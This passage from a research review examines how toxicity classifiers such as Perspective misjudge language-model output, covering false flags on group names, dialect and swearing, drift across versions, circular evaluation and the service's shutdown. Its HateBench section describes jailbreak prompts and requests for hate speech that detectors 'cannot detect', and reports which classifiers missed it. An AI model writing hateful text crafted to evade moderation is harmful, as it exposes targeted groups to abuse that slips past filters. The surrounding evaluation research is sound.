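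Whether language models can replace human raters is also unsettled. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's tests, changing only the rating scale moved a judge's average toxicity rating by up to 0.93 points, nearly as much as Perspective's average error. A scale from −3 to 3 made judges rate too high, perhaps because they treated zero as "neutral". Averaging the ratings of judges built on three different models cut the deviation from human ratings by 35%.

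### Which models people have rated

Other recent studies have people label replies from newer models, but for safety instead of toxicity, and compare those labels only with the labels of language-model judges or safety classifiers. *SoSBench* (2025) used replies about hazardous science from six models, including GPT-4.1 and Grok-3-mini. GPT-5, used as a judge, matched 85% of the human labels. In *IndicSafe* (2026), 18 bilingual annotators labelled 3,000 replies as safe, unsafe, ambiguous or a refusal, and GPT-4o agreed with them at a Cohen's kappa of 0.64.

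No study seems to have compared a comment-trained classifier with people's toxicity ratings of replies from the strongest models of 2026. Grok 4.1 comes closest, but it wrote single sentences on request. Becker and colleagues labelled 100 texts each from GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS by hand, and GPT-5-mini agreed with every label. That agreement is unsurprising because GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS wrote no hate speech. These comparisons use models from 2026, such as GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, only as judges.

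## Errors examined text by text

Benchmark scores show how often a classifier and people disagree, but not what in a text causes the disagreement. To find causes, several research teams have read individual generated texts that a classifier misjudged, or changed texts word by word to see what changes the score. Their examples help identify causes but don't reliably show how common each mistake is, because researchers tend to publish the striking ones.

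Most of the examples are false positives, and a single word or part of a word seems to trigger many of them. The classifiers make most of the same mistakes on comments written by people, although some are more frequent in generated text.

### Cut-off words

The 20-token limit in RealToxicityPrompts can cut a harmless word such as "assistant" to "ass" at the end of a continuation. Welbl and colleagues therefore repeated their automatic evaluation with continuations of up to 100 tokens that end with a complete sentence. The table gives the share of non-toxic prompts for which Perspective flagged at least one of 25 continuations.

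| Version of the model | Cut at 20 tokens | Complete sentences, up to 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Data filter at 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Data filter at 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Data filter at 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Output filter | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Assuming flags are independent, the change removed about 5 to 8 flags per 1,000 continuations from each of the first four models, although the unmodified model started with 23 per 1,000 and the most heavily filtered one with 7. Cut-off words would produce this pattern, because removing toxic documents from the training data does not stop a model from writing "assistant", which can be cut off after "ass". They are probably not the only reason, because a longer text also gives the classifier more context, and one rude word may count for less among 70 others.

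People rarely post comments that stop in the middle of a word, so classifiers' mistakes on such text come from the way researchers sample generated text. Ending each text at a complete sentence avoids these mistakes.

### Beer, food and music

Some harmless texts get very high toxicity scores for no obvious reason. Welbl and colleagues print seven such texts from the model with both the strictest data filter and the output filter. The seven include a description of an ale (0.90), a passage about salmon and oysters (0.90), a review of truffle oil (0.87) and an advertisement for learning "double bass and a bassoon in just 10 weeks" (0.95).

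Three of the seven texts contain a word, or part of a word, that could be rude in another context. One is about a music app with "Idiot" in its name (0.81), another includes "bass" and "bassoon", which contain "ass", and the third, about television ratings (0.95), mentions a "smash hit". The four texts about food and drink contain nothing similar, and the researchers do not say what triggered any of the scores. Replacing one word at a time and scoring each version would show which words raised the score, but Jigsaw has since replaced the model that produced these scores.

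Such texts may be extremely rare. The researchers used this heavily filtered model to generate 100 continuations for each of 35,000 prompts, or 3.5 million texts. If only one harmless text in 100,000 scored as high as the ale example, they would still have had about 35 to choose from.

Single words can mislead a classifier on comments too, as Detoxify's score for "stupid essay" shows. Such errors are probably more common on generated text, because a model that continues web pages writes about truffle oil and bassoons far more often than people do on Wikipedia's talk pages.

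### The word "gay" and other names of groups

The best-documented false positives are on texts that mention a minority group. In Welbl and colleagues' study, the word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of the unmodified model's continuations but in 4.1% of those that Perspective scored above 0.5, so a continuation with the word was about six times as likely to be flagged as the average continuation. With the strictest data filter, "gay" appeared in 30.2% of flagged continuations, and "muslim" appeared in 11.7%, up from 3.9%.

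One of the researchers read 50 randomly chosen flagged continuations and judged 32% to be false positives, 34% toxic and 34% unclear. Depending on the unclear cases, between 32% and 66% of these flags were wrong, though this is one person's reading of a small sample. One false positive, which recommends a city for "a gay and lesbian weekend break", scored 0.80. Another, about a parent's pride in a gay son, scored 0.52.

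The share rose from 4.1% to 30.2% because filtering mainly removed flags on texts that did not contain "gay". Perspective did not become more biased, since the same classifier scored both models. Judging from the toxicity probabilities, and again assuming independent flags, the strictest filter cut the total number of flags to between a third and an eleventh of what it had been. On that estimate, the number of flagged texts containing "gay" fell by at most a third and may have doubled, while flags on all other texts fell by at least three quarters.

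The problem is probably smaller in ordinary use than on the benchmark. Gehman and colleagues chose the benchmark's sentences in equal numbers from each part of Perspective's toxicity scale. Because Perspective scores sentences with the word "gay" too high, such sentences are likely to be over-represented among the prompts, and models tend to continue a prompt about gay people with more text about them.

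The same mistake occurs on comments. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2018) linked it to training data in which words for minority groups are more common in toxic texts than in harmless ones. According to *ToxiGen*, more than 93% of the mentions of Jewish people in Social Bias Frames, a collection of social media posts, are in toxic posts, so a classifier trained on that collection could flag every such mention and be right more than 93% of the time.

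### Which words move the score

To test the influence of single words, Shen and colleagues replaced one word at a time with a placeholder in 1,000 random texts from HateBench and measured how much each classifier's score changed. They left out words that appeared fewer than 20 times and ranked the rest.

"Gay" ranked first for Perspective, OpenAI's moderation service and TweetHate. Perspective's top 15 also included "whites", "lesbian", "islanders", "asians" and "bisexual", as well as words such as "inferior", "burden" and "weak". TweetHate was trained on tweets, so this sensitivity is not limited to classifiers trained on Jigsaw's comments.

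A large influence is not always a mistake. The researchers used Perspective's identity-attack score, which should fall when an insult no longer names a group, because the insult no longer attacks that group. But the requests used to generate the texts named 34 groups equally often, and Christians, Muslims and Jews do not appear in Perspective's top 15. Some groups' names therefore seem to affect Perspective's score more than others.

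Perspective's F1 score on generated text was lowest for texts about gay people (0.667) and highest for texts about Christians (0.933). On human posts, its score for gay people was 0.804, well above its overall 0.679. A likely reason is that online posts about gay people are often hostile, so a classifier that treats the word "gay" as a warning sign is often right. In HateBench, half of the requests were friendly or neutral and only 38% of the texts about gay people were hateful, so treating the word that way led to more mistakes.

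Becker and colleagues report a much worse result, with Perspective wrongly flagging 508 texts about gay people and rightly flagging 87. They attribute this to their choice of threshold. One of the misjudged texts begins "Gay people are awesome, and I wouldn't want to be straight."

The reported counts cannot be correct. The original set has 222 texts about gay people and the new one has 314, a total of 536, fewer than the 595 flags. The threshold cannot explain so many mistakes either, because Perspective's precision and recall on the original texts imply about 950 false positives in the replication, compared with about 920 in the original study. The 595 may include human posts, which the team also scored. The example is still a clear false positive, but the 508 figure is too uncertain to use.

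Error rates can also differ between groups because a test includes different kinds of sentences for each group. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) compared how language models classify hate speech when only the group named in a sentence changes. One model, GLM, wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. With the sentences held constant, its excess error for Black people was only 3.6 percentage points. Eight of its 13 false positives for Black people were on slurs that members of the group have reclaimed, which the test includes only for some groups. False positives on texts about gay people mostly involved reclaimed slurs and homonyms, words that look like a slur but mean something else.

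Newer models with much broader training therefore still make some of the same mistakes as comment-trained classifiers. HateBench does not control for differences in the texts, because language models wrote different texts about each group, so part of the gap between 0.667 and 0.933 may come from those differences.

### What happens to a model filtered with these scores

When developers filter training data with Perspective, its mistakes affect what the model learns. Welbl and colleagues measured this effect on Wikipedia sentences using the model's loss, which is higher when the model predicts a text less well. Without filtering, the model had nearly the same loss on sentences about female and male actors (3.414 and 3.412). With filtering, the loss rose more for the sentences about women. Among sentences about four ethnic groups, those about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss without filtering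 and the largest increase with it.

Filtering the output can do similar damage without changing the loss much. Suppose a filter always accepts a text it considers harmless, and accepts one it considers toxic with probability ε. Welbl and colleagues prove that such a filter raises the loss per token on a text of n tokens by at most

−ln(ε) / n

If the filter treated texts about women as toxic and accepted only one in 100 million of them, the model would almost never write about women, but its loss on a 200-token text about them would rise by at most ln(100 million) / 200 ≈ 0.09 per token. The team measured increases of 0.09 to 0.13 for a version that writes four texts and keeps the one with the lowest toxicity score, and increases this small do not rule out a strong bias.

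### Dialect

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) found that toxicity classifiers give higher scores to human posts in African-American English than to those in other English. Welbl and colleagues confirmed this for Perspective, which scored 27.9% of tweets in African-American English above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of tweets in White-aligned English. A statistical model inferred each tweet's dialect, and nobody rated the tweets for toxicity, so some of the gap could reflect real differences in content.

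The problem also occurs with human-written posts. In *How AI Fails* (2025), at every threshold, a toxicity model wrongly flagged a larger share of harmless posts in African-American English than in Standard American English. The median score for the posts in African-American English was about 0.05, so at high thresholds the difference comes from a minority of them.

The evidence on generated text comes mainly from Welbl and colleagues, who had language models continue the tweets. Perspective's toxicity probability was 0.72 for continuations of tweets in African-American English and 0.59 for continuations of the others. Raters found the two sets about equally toxic, but they judged only 100 texts per dialect, too few to rule out a small real difference.

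The bias is no larger for the continuations than for the tweets. If flags were independent, the probabilities correspond to 1.4 times as many flags on single continuations after tweets in African-American English, and 1.8 times as many on the tweets themselves. With the strictest data filter, the ratio for continuations was about 1.6. The gap may be smaller for continuations because the model seldom continued in the dialect, which made up only 0.07% of its training documents.

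Human ratings may also be biased. Sap and colleagues developed instructions that prompt raters to consider the writer's likely race and dialect, to reduce racial bias in their labels. Welbl and colleagues did not use these instructions, partly because they consider reclaimed slurs unsafe in text from a machine. If their raters judged the dialect too harshly, the ratings would make Perspective look less biased than it is.

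### Friendly swearing

GPT-4's harmless texts in HateBench contained profanity three times as often as GPT-3.5's, and Perspective wrongly flagged many more of them. Shen and colleagues' figures make it possible to estimate how much of the difference comes from swearing. Let p be the share of harmless texts with profanity that Perspective flags, and c the share of harmless texts without it. If both shares are the same for the two models, then

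0.17p + 0.83c = 0.185 for GPT-3.5

0.53p + 0.47c = 0.537 for GPT-4

The solution is p = 1.00 and c = 0.02, so the figures fit a classifier that flags nearly every harmless text with profanity and one in fifty without it. Real rates probably differ somewhat between the two models, but swearing alone is enough to explain the drop. GPT-4's richer vocabulary, which Shen and colleagues also cite as a cause, may have played no part.

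Removing one word at a time to measure its influence on Perspective's score understates the effect of swearing. The jailbreak prompts demanded several swear words per sentence, so when one is removed, the others remain and the score hardly changes. This may explain why no swear word is among Perspective's 15 most influential words.

These were false positives on the identity-attack score, which should measure hostility towards a group rather than profanity. OpenAI's moderation service made a similar mistake when it classified GPT-4's profane praise of women's multitasking as hate speech. A language model can be instructed to avoid this mistake, and Becker and colleagues told GPT-5-mini that profane language is not necessarily hate speech and gave it a profane tribute to Native American cultures as a harmless example. That may be one reason it made less than half as many mistakes as Perspective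 on GPT-4's texts.

Mild swearing raises scores on ordinary continuations too. One text from the unmodified DeepMind model, a complaint about a late business school project that ends "Damn, that's just rude," scored 0.75, although the paper gives no human rating for it.

Fiction can also get a high toxicity score. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) includes a scene by Mistral-Nemo, a 2024 language model, in which a character swears on learning that his murder will be live-streamed. The classifier Detoxify scored it 0.9956. The study treats such texts as toxic, so the score is not necessarily a mistake. But a wide range of texts scored 0.995 or more, so a score that high cannot distinguish a swearing character from direct abuse.

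*Whispering Experts* cites earlier studies of Perspective's well-known sensitivity to profanity in human text. This sensitivity causes more errors on generated text when users ask a model to swear, as in HateBench's jailbreak prompts.

### Hostility without rude words

Evidence on the toxic texts a classifier misses comes from studies in which people labelled texts regardless of their score, because researchers who read only flagged texts do not see the missed ones.

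*ToxiGen* compares HateBERT's judgments with people's on a sample of 8,960 statements written by GPT-3. For about half of them, the researchers steered GPT-3 towards texts that HateBERT gets wrong. Among the other statements, HateBERT misjudged 27% of those that people called toxic and 11% of those they called harmless. On the steered statements, the error rates were 59% and 16%. The paper's examples of missed toxicity include a claim that a group is good at sports and entertainment but not much else, which is insulting but contains no rude words. Its examples of harmless text judged toxic include "child abuse is wrong, racism is wrong, sexism is wrong".

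Shen and colleagues ran a similar test on classifiers trained on Jigsaw's comments, which HateBERT was not. They asked GPT-3.5 for harmful statements that hate speech detectors could not detect. Separately, they told it to act as a racist and give its general impressions of a group. They labelled 100 of the resulting texts by hand. Their percentages imply the following counts.

| Detector | Hateful texts caught, "cannot be detected" request (of 22) | Hateful texts caught, "act as a racist" request (of 30) |
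|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 14 | 25 |
| Detoxify original | 12 | 25 |
| Detoxify unbiased | 17 | 29 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 20 | 30 |
| TweetHate | 21 | 30 |

Perspective caught 64% of the hateful texts that GPT-3.5 wrote to avoid detection, compared with 87% in the main HateBench set. The sample is small, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop. OpenAI's service and TweetHate still caught almost all of these texts, so they were not too subtle for a classifier to detect.

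Longer texts can be hostile throughout without using a rude word. *They are uncultured* (2024) examined generated conversations about race and caste that contained veiled threats and slights but no profanity. Perspective's scores were mostly below 0.3, and Detoxify's were close to 0. The study used language models to detect the harm, so it shows that two kinds of automatic rater disagree, which is weaker evidence than the tests with human labels.

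Relying on the names of groups can cause both false positives and missed toxicity. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of five commercial moderation services, found that the services rely heavily on these names. They flagged too many harmless texts containing words such as "Jews" or "Gays", and missed coded hate speech that names no group, especially when it was aimed at LGBTQ+ people or people with disabilities. Lowering the threshold would catch more of the coded texts but also flag more harmless ones.

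Polite hostility is about as hard to detect in human writing as in text from language models. Before retraining, HateBERT did almost as badly on implicit hate speech from Twitter as on GPT-3's statements. *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) found that toxicity detection was 20% more accurate on GPT-3's statements than on human text. Those statements came from *ToxiGen* and made up 40% of the test data. If the training data had a similar mix, some of the classifiers had already learned from GPT-3's writing, which would make its statements easier to classify.

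Generated text mainly changes how much polite hostility a classifier has to judge. A classifier can look accurate on human posts full of insults even if it misses subtle hostility. A language model will write hundreds of hostile statements without insults when asked, as GPT-3 did for *ToxiGen*, and a classifier that relies on rude words will miss a much larger share of these statements.

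## Rescoring studies and surveys of how the classifiers are used

Several of the errors described so far come from versions of Perspective that nobody can run any more. Jigsaw kept retraining the service, so the same text could get different scores a year apart. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues measured this effect in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* by rescoring old texts.

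### RealToxicityPrompts in 2020 and 2023

Gehman and colleagues drew equal numbers of sentences from each quarter of Perspective's 2020 scale. In February 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same sentences with Perspective.

| Toxicity score | Sentences in 2020 | Sentences in February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 25,000 | 48,600 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 25,000 | 25,796 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 25,000 | 19,719 |
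| 0.75 to 1 | 25,000 | 5,228 |

Scores for the prompts, which are the first halves of these sentences, changed in the same way. The number of prompts scoring above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went the other way. The paper reports a 49% fall, but its counts work out to 46%.

Many of the old scores were plainly wrong. A prompt about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, dropped from 0.87 to 0.01, one containing "Are you developing an IoT product" from 0.78 to 0.02, and one about arthropods from 0.84 to 0.11. Most of the biggest increases were for swear words inside longer or misspelled words, such as "They have made assloads of animated shorts", which rose from 0.14 to 0.60. The model that Jigsaw introduced in 2022 reads text character by character, which probably helps with rare and run-together words. The new scores aren't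 always better, since few readers would leave a discussion over "assloads". These are the most extreme changes out of 100,000, and nobody collected human labels for the rest.

Some of the drop would have happened even if Perspective had not become more lenient. High scores are rare in web text, so a sample that takes a quarter of its sentences from the top of the scale includes many that were scored too high by mistake. An equally accurate classifier that made different mistakes would give most of those sentences lower scores. This can't explain the whole drop, because Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored continuations written by GPT-2 and other early models, which nobody had selected by score, and the models' toxicity scores fell too.

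### Old labels mixed with new scores

Researchers who use RealToxicityPrompts usually score their model's continuations themselves but keep the 2020 labels that divide the prompts into toxic and non-toxic. Since 2022, their tables have therefore combined results from two versions of Perspective.

The effect is clearest in an example from HELM (*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*), a public benchmark that runs many language models through the same tests. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored its texts in April 2023. The scores for continuations by Luminous-supreme, a model from Aleph Alpha, had hardly changed. With the 2020 prompt labels, Perspective flagged 8.5% of the model's continuations after toxic prompts and 2.7% after non-toxic ones. With new prompt labels, the figures were 11.7% and 3.0%.

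Both figures rose although the texts and their scores stayed practically the same. The prompts that lost their toxic label were the mildest in the toxic group, so removing them raised that group's average. They were still a little more provocative than the typical non-toxic prompt, so adding them to the non-toxic group raised its average too. Papers that keep the old labels make a model look less toxic than it would with consistent labels.

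### The HELM ranking

At the time, HELM ranked 37 models by the share of their continuations that Perspective flagged. The organisers scored each model when they added it, so the table mixed scores from different dates. After rescoring, 13 models had different scores and there were 24 changes of rank. Microsoft's TNLGv2 7B stayed at 0.096 but dropped two places because other models' scores improved.

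OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved furthest, from 35th place to 23rd, though its flagged share fell only 1.7 percentage points, from 10.7% to 9.0%, because the models in that part of the table had very similar scores. HELM used 1,000 prompts, so a share near 10% has a sampling error of up to about one percentage point, and many of those differences in rank probably meant little even before the rescoring. The least toxic models kept their positions almost exactly. HELM was only about six months old at the time, which limits how much the scores could have drifted.

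HELM's figures also differ from those in papers that follow the RealToxicityPrompts procedure, even when both use the same version of Perspective. HELM generates five continuations per prompt instead of 25, and its default settings can make all five identical. It counts identical toxic texts once but still divides by five, so a model that writes the same insult five times scores 0.2 instead of 1.

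### Comparing detoxification methods from different years

Detoxification papers often copy older methods' results from previous papers. The UDDIA paper, from late 2022, reported an expected maximum toxicity of 0.332 for its method and compared it with results for older methods copied from the 2021 DEXPERTS paper. A few months later, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same UDDIA texts and got 0.236. They found no announcement from Jigsaw that would explain the difference. When they also rescored the older methods, UDDIA looked worse relative to them than it had in print, and GPT-2 fine-tuned on non-toxic web text looked better.

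A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how much a change of Perspective version can matter. Suppose the old version flags 3% of harmless texts and 80% of toxic ones, and the new version flags 1% and 75%. If 5% of a model's texts are toxic, the old version flags 6.9% of its output and the new one 4.7%. An equally good method published later, and scored with the new version, would seem to remove almost a third more of the toxicity. If only 0.2% of the texts are toxic, the flagged share falls from 3.2% to 1.1%, an apparent reduction of almost two thirds. A change of version matters more for cleaner models because false positives make up more of what Perspective flags.

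*Quark* may compare scores from different versions of Perspective. It reports toxicity probabilities of 0.520 for GPT-2 and 0.128 for DEXPERTS, identical to those in the DEXPERTS paper a year earlier, so Lu and colleagues may have reused the old scores. If they scored their own model's text with a later version, part of the gap between DEXPERTS's 0.128 and Quark's 0.035 comes from the change in Perspective. Their human comparisons do not depend on the version.

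Rescoring all the texts at once solves the problem, provided the researchers published their models' texts. Pozzobon and colleagues therefore ask researchers to release those texts along with the date of scoring. They also suggest that benchmarks like HELM keep a fixed set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a model, so that a change in the scores reveals a new version of the classifier. *Debiasing should be Good and Bad* (2023) takes the simpler approach of stating that its Perspective values are only a snapshot.

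### What happens to the agreement figures

Measurements of how well Perspective agrees with people also apply only to the version tested, and DeepMind made its measurements before the service was rebuilt. The newer model might well give low scores to the harmless texts about ale and truffle oil, as it did with the football club. It might also agree with raters more closely overall, but the rescoring doesn't show this, because Pozzobon and colleagues compared Perspective only with itself. Testing it would require rescoring the texts that DeepMind's raters judged, and no study seems to have done so.

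The general arguments about rare toxicity and selection after detoxification do not depend on the version. So far, the results for polite hostility don't either, since Perspective still scored Grok's sentences too low in 2026.

There is also some evidence that Perspective became more stable, since Becker and colleagues' overall result for it on the HateBench texts was almost the same as the original team's. That comparison covers only the identity-attack score on one collection.

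### How 241 papers used Perspective

For their review, Hartmann and colleagues searched three databases of academic papers, read the passages that mention Perspective and sorted the papers by what they used it for.

| Main use | Papers |
|---|---|
| A baseline to compare other classifiers with | 83 |
| Evaluating language models | 61 |
| Measuring toxicity in social science | 50 |
| Filtering training data | 29 |
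| None (the paper is a critique of Perspective) | 18 |

Studies of language models account for 90 of the 241 papers, more than a third. Those 90 papers use Perspective to measure toxicity, so its errors directly affect their results.

These counts are approximate. One of the researchers assigned the labels, and a language model's labels matched them on the type of use in only 80% of cases, although a second look changed just three labels. The filtering category also seems broader than its name, because it includes *ToxicChat*, whose team used Perspective to discard harmless messages before labelling the rest. Each paper has only one label, so the table can't show how many papers used classifiers for both filtering and evaluation. DeepMind's study used Perspective for both but counts as filtering.

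Researchers used Perspective largely because it was free and fast, and partly out of habit. *Toxicity in ChatGPT* (2023), which scored more than half a million texts, notes that other researchers use Perspective widely and that HELM recommends it despite some concerns. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu, 2026) mentions its "established credibility in academic research". Neither convenience nor habit is evidence that Perspective's scores are right for generated text.

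### The case for choosing it anyway

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) gives a better argument. The researchers knew that newer detectors led the rankings for hate speech, but they preferred a heavily tested tool with known limits to ones that were "potentially better but largely unproven". Readers can allow for a measuring tool's bias if they know about it.

This principle is reasonable, but it worked less well here than it should have. Most of the testing had been on comments, and readers can allow for a bias found there only if it is the same on model-generated text. HELM did publish every text its models generated so that others could check whether the conclusions depended on the detector. Pozzobon and colleagues could not have rescored the benchmark otherwise.

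Hartmann and colleagues, who are among Perspective's harshest critics, caution that a long list of criticisms does not mean Perspective was worse than its closed competitors. Jigsaw published descriptions of its models, some of its training data and tests of its own biases, so outsiders could find Perspective's faults. The competitors have published much less. Hartmann and colleagues also cite a study of hate speech on Twitter in which Perspective performed very poorly but still beat the academic models.

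### Filtering and grading with the same tool

Suppose a developer has 100,000 documents, of which 1,000 are toxic. Perspective flags 700 of the toxic documents and wrongly flags 600 harmless ones, many of them about gay people. The developer deletes all 1,300 and runs Perspective again to check the result. It flags nothing, even though 300 toxic documents remain and 600 harmless ones are gone. The second run cannot reveal either kind of error, because Perspective scores each document the same way both times.

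A language model trained on the remaining documents learns from the 300 toxic ones that Perspective missed, and Perspective will probably miss similar text when the model writes it. The model has also seen fewer harmless documents about gay people, and a toxicity score does not measure whether this made it worse at writing about them. Hartmann and colleagues call this circular evaluation and argue that it amplifies errors, because mistakes in the filter appear as successes in the evaluation.

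The degree of circularity varies. A model doesn't copy its training data exactly, so Perspective still flags some of its output, and those flags are informative. Hartmann and colleagues cite DEXPERTS as a method built on Perspective's scores, but its helper models learned from comments labelled by Jigsaw's raters. This makes the circularity weaker, because the method and its evaluation share raters but not all the peculiarities of one classifier. Hartmann and colleagues say that their argument rests on qualitative evidence, and they did not measure the amplification.

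Human raters also found the filtered models less toxic, so the improvement is real, but using the same classifier to filter and grade a model exaggerates it. A developer can avoid this by having people, or a classifier trained on different data, grade the result.

### The first 501 characters

Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of each text. They cite a 2023 study of a cybercrime forum for this and note that Jigsaw's published documentation does not mention the limit. In English, 501 characters is about 85 words.

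This cutoff makes no difference for RealToxicityPrompts, because a prompt and its 20-token continuation together come to about 130 characters. DeepMind's longer continuations, at up to 100 tokens or about 400 characters, would mostly fit too, but a chatbot's reply often does not. A 300-word reply has about 1,750 characters, so Perspective would score less than a third of it. If one sentence in the reply is abusive and is equally likely to be anywhere, there is a 29% chance that Perspective would receive it. The real chance is probably lower, since chatbots tend to open politely and villains in stories seldom insult people in the first paragraph.

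Because only the start of a long text is scored, low scores for long replies are weak evidence that the replies are harmless. The limit can also hide false positives, since a quoted insult near the end doesn't raise the score. If the limit already applied in 2021, DeepMind's filter scored each web page only on its opening, which may also help explain why a model trained on the cleanest pages still wrote passages with high scores.

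Researchers can split a long reply into 500-character pieces and score each one, but taking the highest score brings back the worst-of-25 problem on a smaller scale.

There is little evidence for the limit. Hartmann and colleagues did not test it themselves, and Pozzobon and colleagues describe the service's main score as covering the whole text. Scoring a long harmless passage twice, once with an insult at the start and once with the same insult at the end, would settle the question, if the service is still running.

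### The closure, and what remains

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of the service, and the date does not appear to have changed since. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access and for higher quotas in February 2026 and offers no help with moving to another tool. It says it is closing the service because AI has advanced and demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen.

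Researchers kept using the service in the meantime. Zhang and colleagues used it to score text from seven small or medium-sized open language models, all from 2024 or earlier. In *SGM*, Wang, MaungMaung and Echizen (2025) used it to grade models that take images as well as text, and mistakenly treated the score as a measure of severity. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (June 2026) still presents Perspective and classifiers trained on Jigsaw's data as common ways to score output.

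Park (2026), in *When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?*, used Perspective more cautiously. Park had a language model rewrite offensive sentences in two ways, once freely and once by changing only the marked words, and asked 31 people which version of each was better. People preferred the free rewrites for 39 of 60 sentences and the restricted ones for 15. On a subset of 30 sentences, the free rewrites also lowered the Perspective score more, by 0.53 against 0.42. Among the milder sentences, people preferred the free version by 26 to 1, but among the stronger ones they preferred the restricted version by 14 to 13. The automatic scores did not reproduce this difference in the samples Park tested, so Park treats them as a diagnostic beside the human judgements.

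Code that people reuse without checking could give wrong results after Perspective shuts down. Park's script, for example, records a score of 0.5 whenever a request to Perspective fails. Every request will fail after the shutdown, so the script would give every sentence 0.5 before and after rewriting and report that no rewrite reduces toxicity.

Other papers have moved to classifiers that researchers can download. *GAPS* (2026) scores continuations of RealToxicityPrompts with a classifier based on RoBERTa, and *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) uses Toxic-BERT, the Detoxify model trained on Wikipedia comments. A downloaded model doesn't change unless the user changes it, which avoids the problem that Pozzobon and colleagues found, but the other problems remain. Detoxify was trained on Jigsaw's contest data, and its documentation warns that it tends to score swearing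 as toxic whatever the tone or intent.

Detoxify can't be directly substituted for Perspective either. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) found a correlation of 0.85 between their scores on tweets, compared with 0.72 between Perspective and OpenAI's moderation service. Even a correlation of 0.85 leaves more than a quarter of the variation in one score unexplained by the other, and the two tools can still flag different shares of texts at a threshold of 0.5. Another drawback of OpenAI's service is that OpenAI can change the model behind it, as Jigsaw did with Perspective.

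To keep old results usable, Hartmann and colleagues scored 77 public data sets between May and August 2026. They published the scores of 5.9 million texts, with the time of each request in place of a version number. The archive includes RealToxicityPrompts, so anyone can compare its scores from 2020, 2023 and 2026. It also includes Civil Comments, ToxicChat and the human posts used in HateBench, all of which have human labels. Researchers could use these labels to find the Detoxify threshold that matches a given Perspective threshold, though the match may differ between kinds of text. The archive does not include ToxiGen or the continuations that DeepMind's raters judged.

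The archive holds scores and record numbers but no texts, and it can't be used to score new text. From January 2027, anyone who wants to compare a new model with an old one will have to score both with another tool. That is possible only if the earlier researchers published the old model's output.
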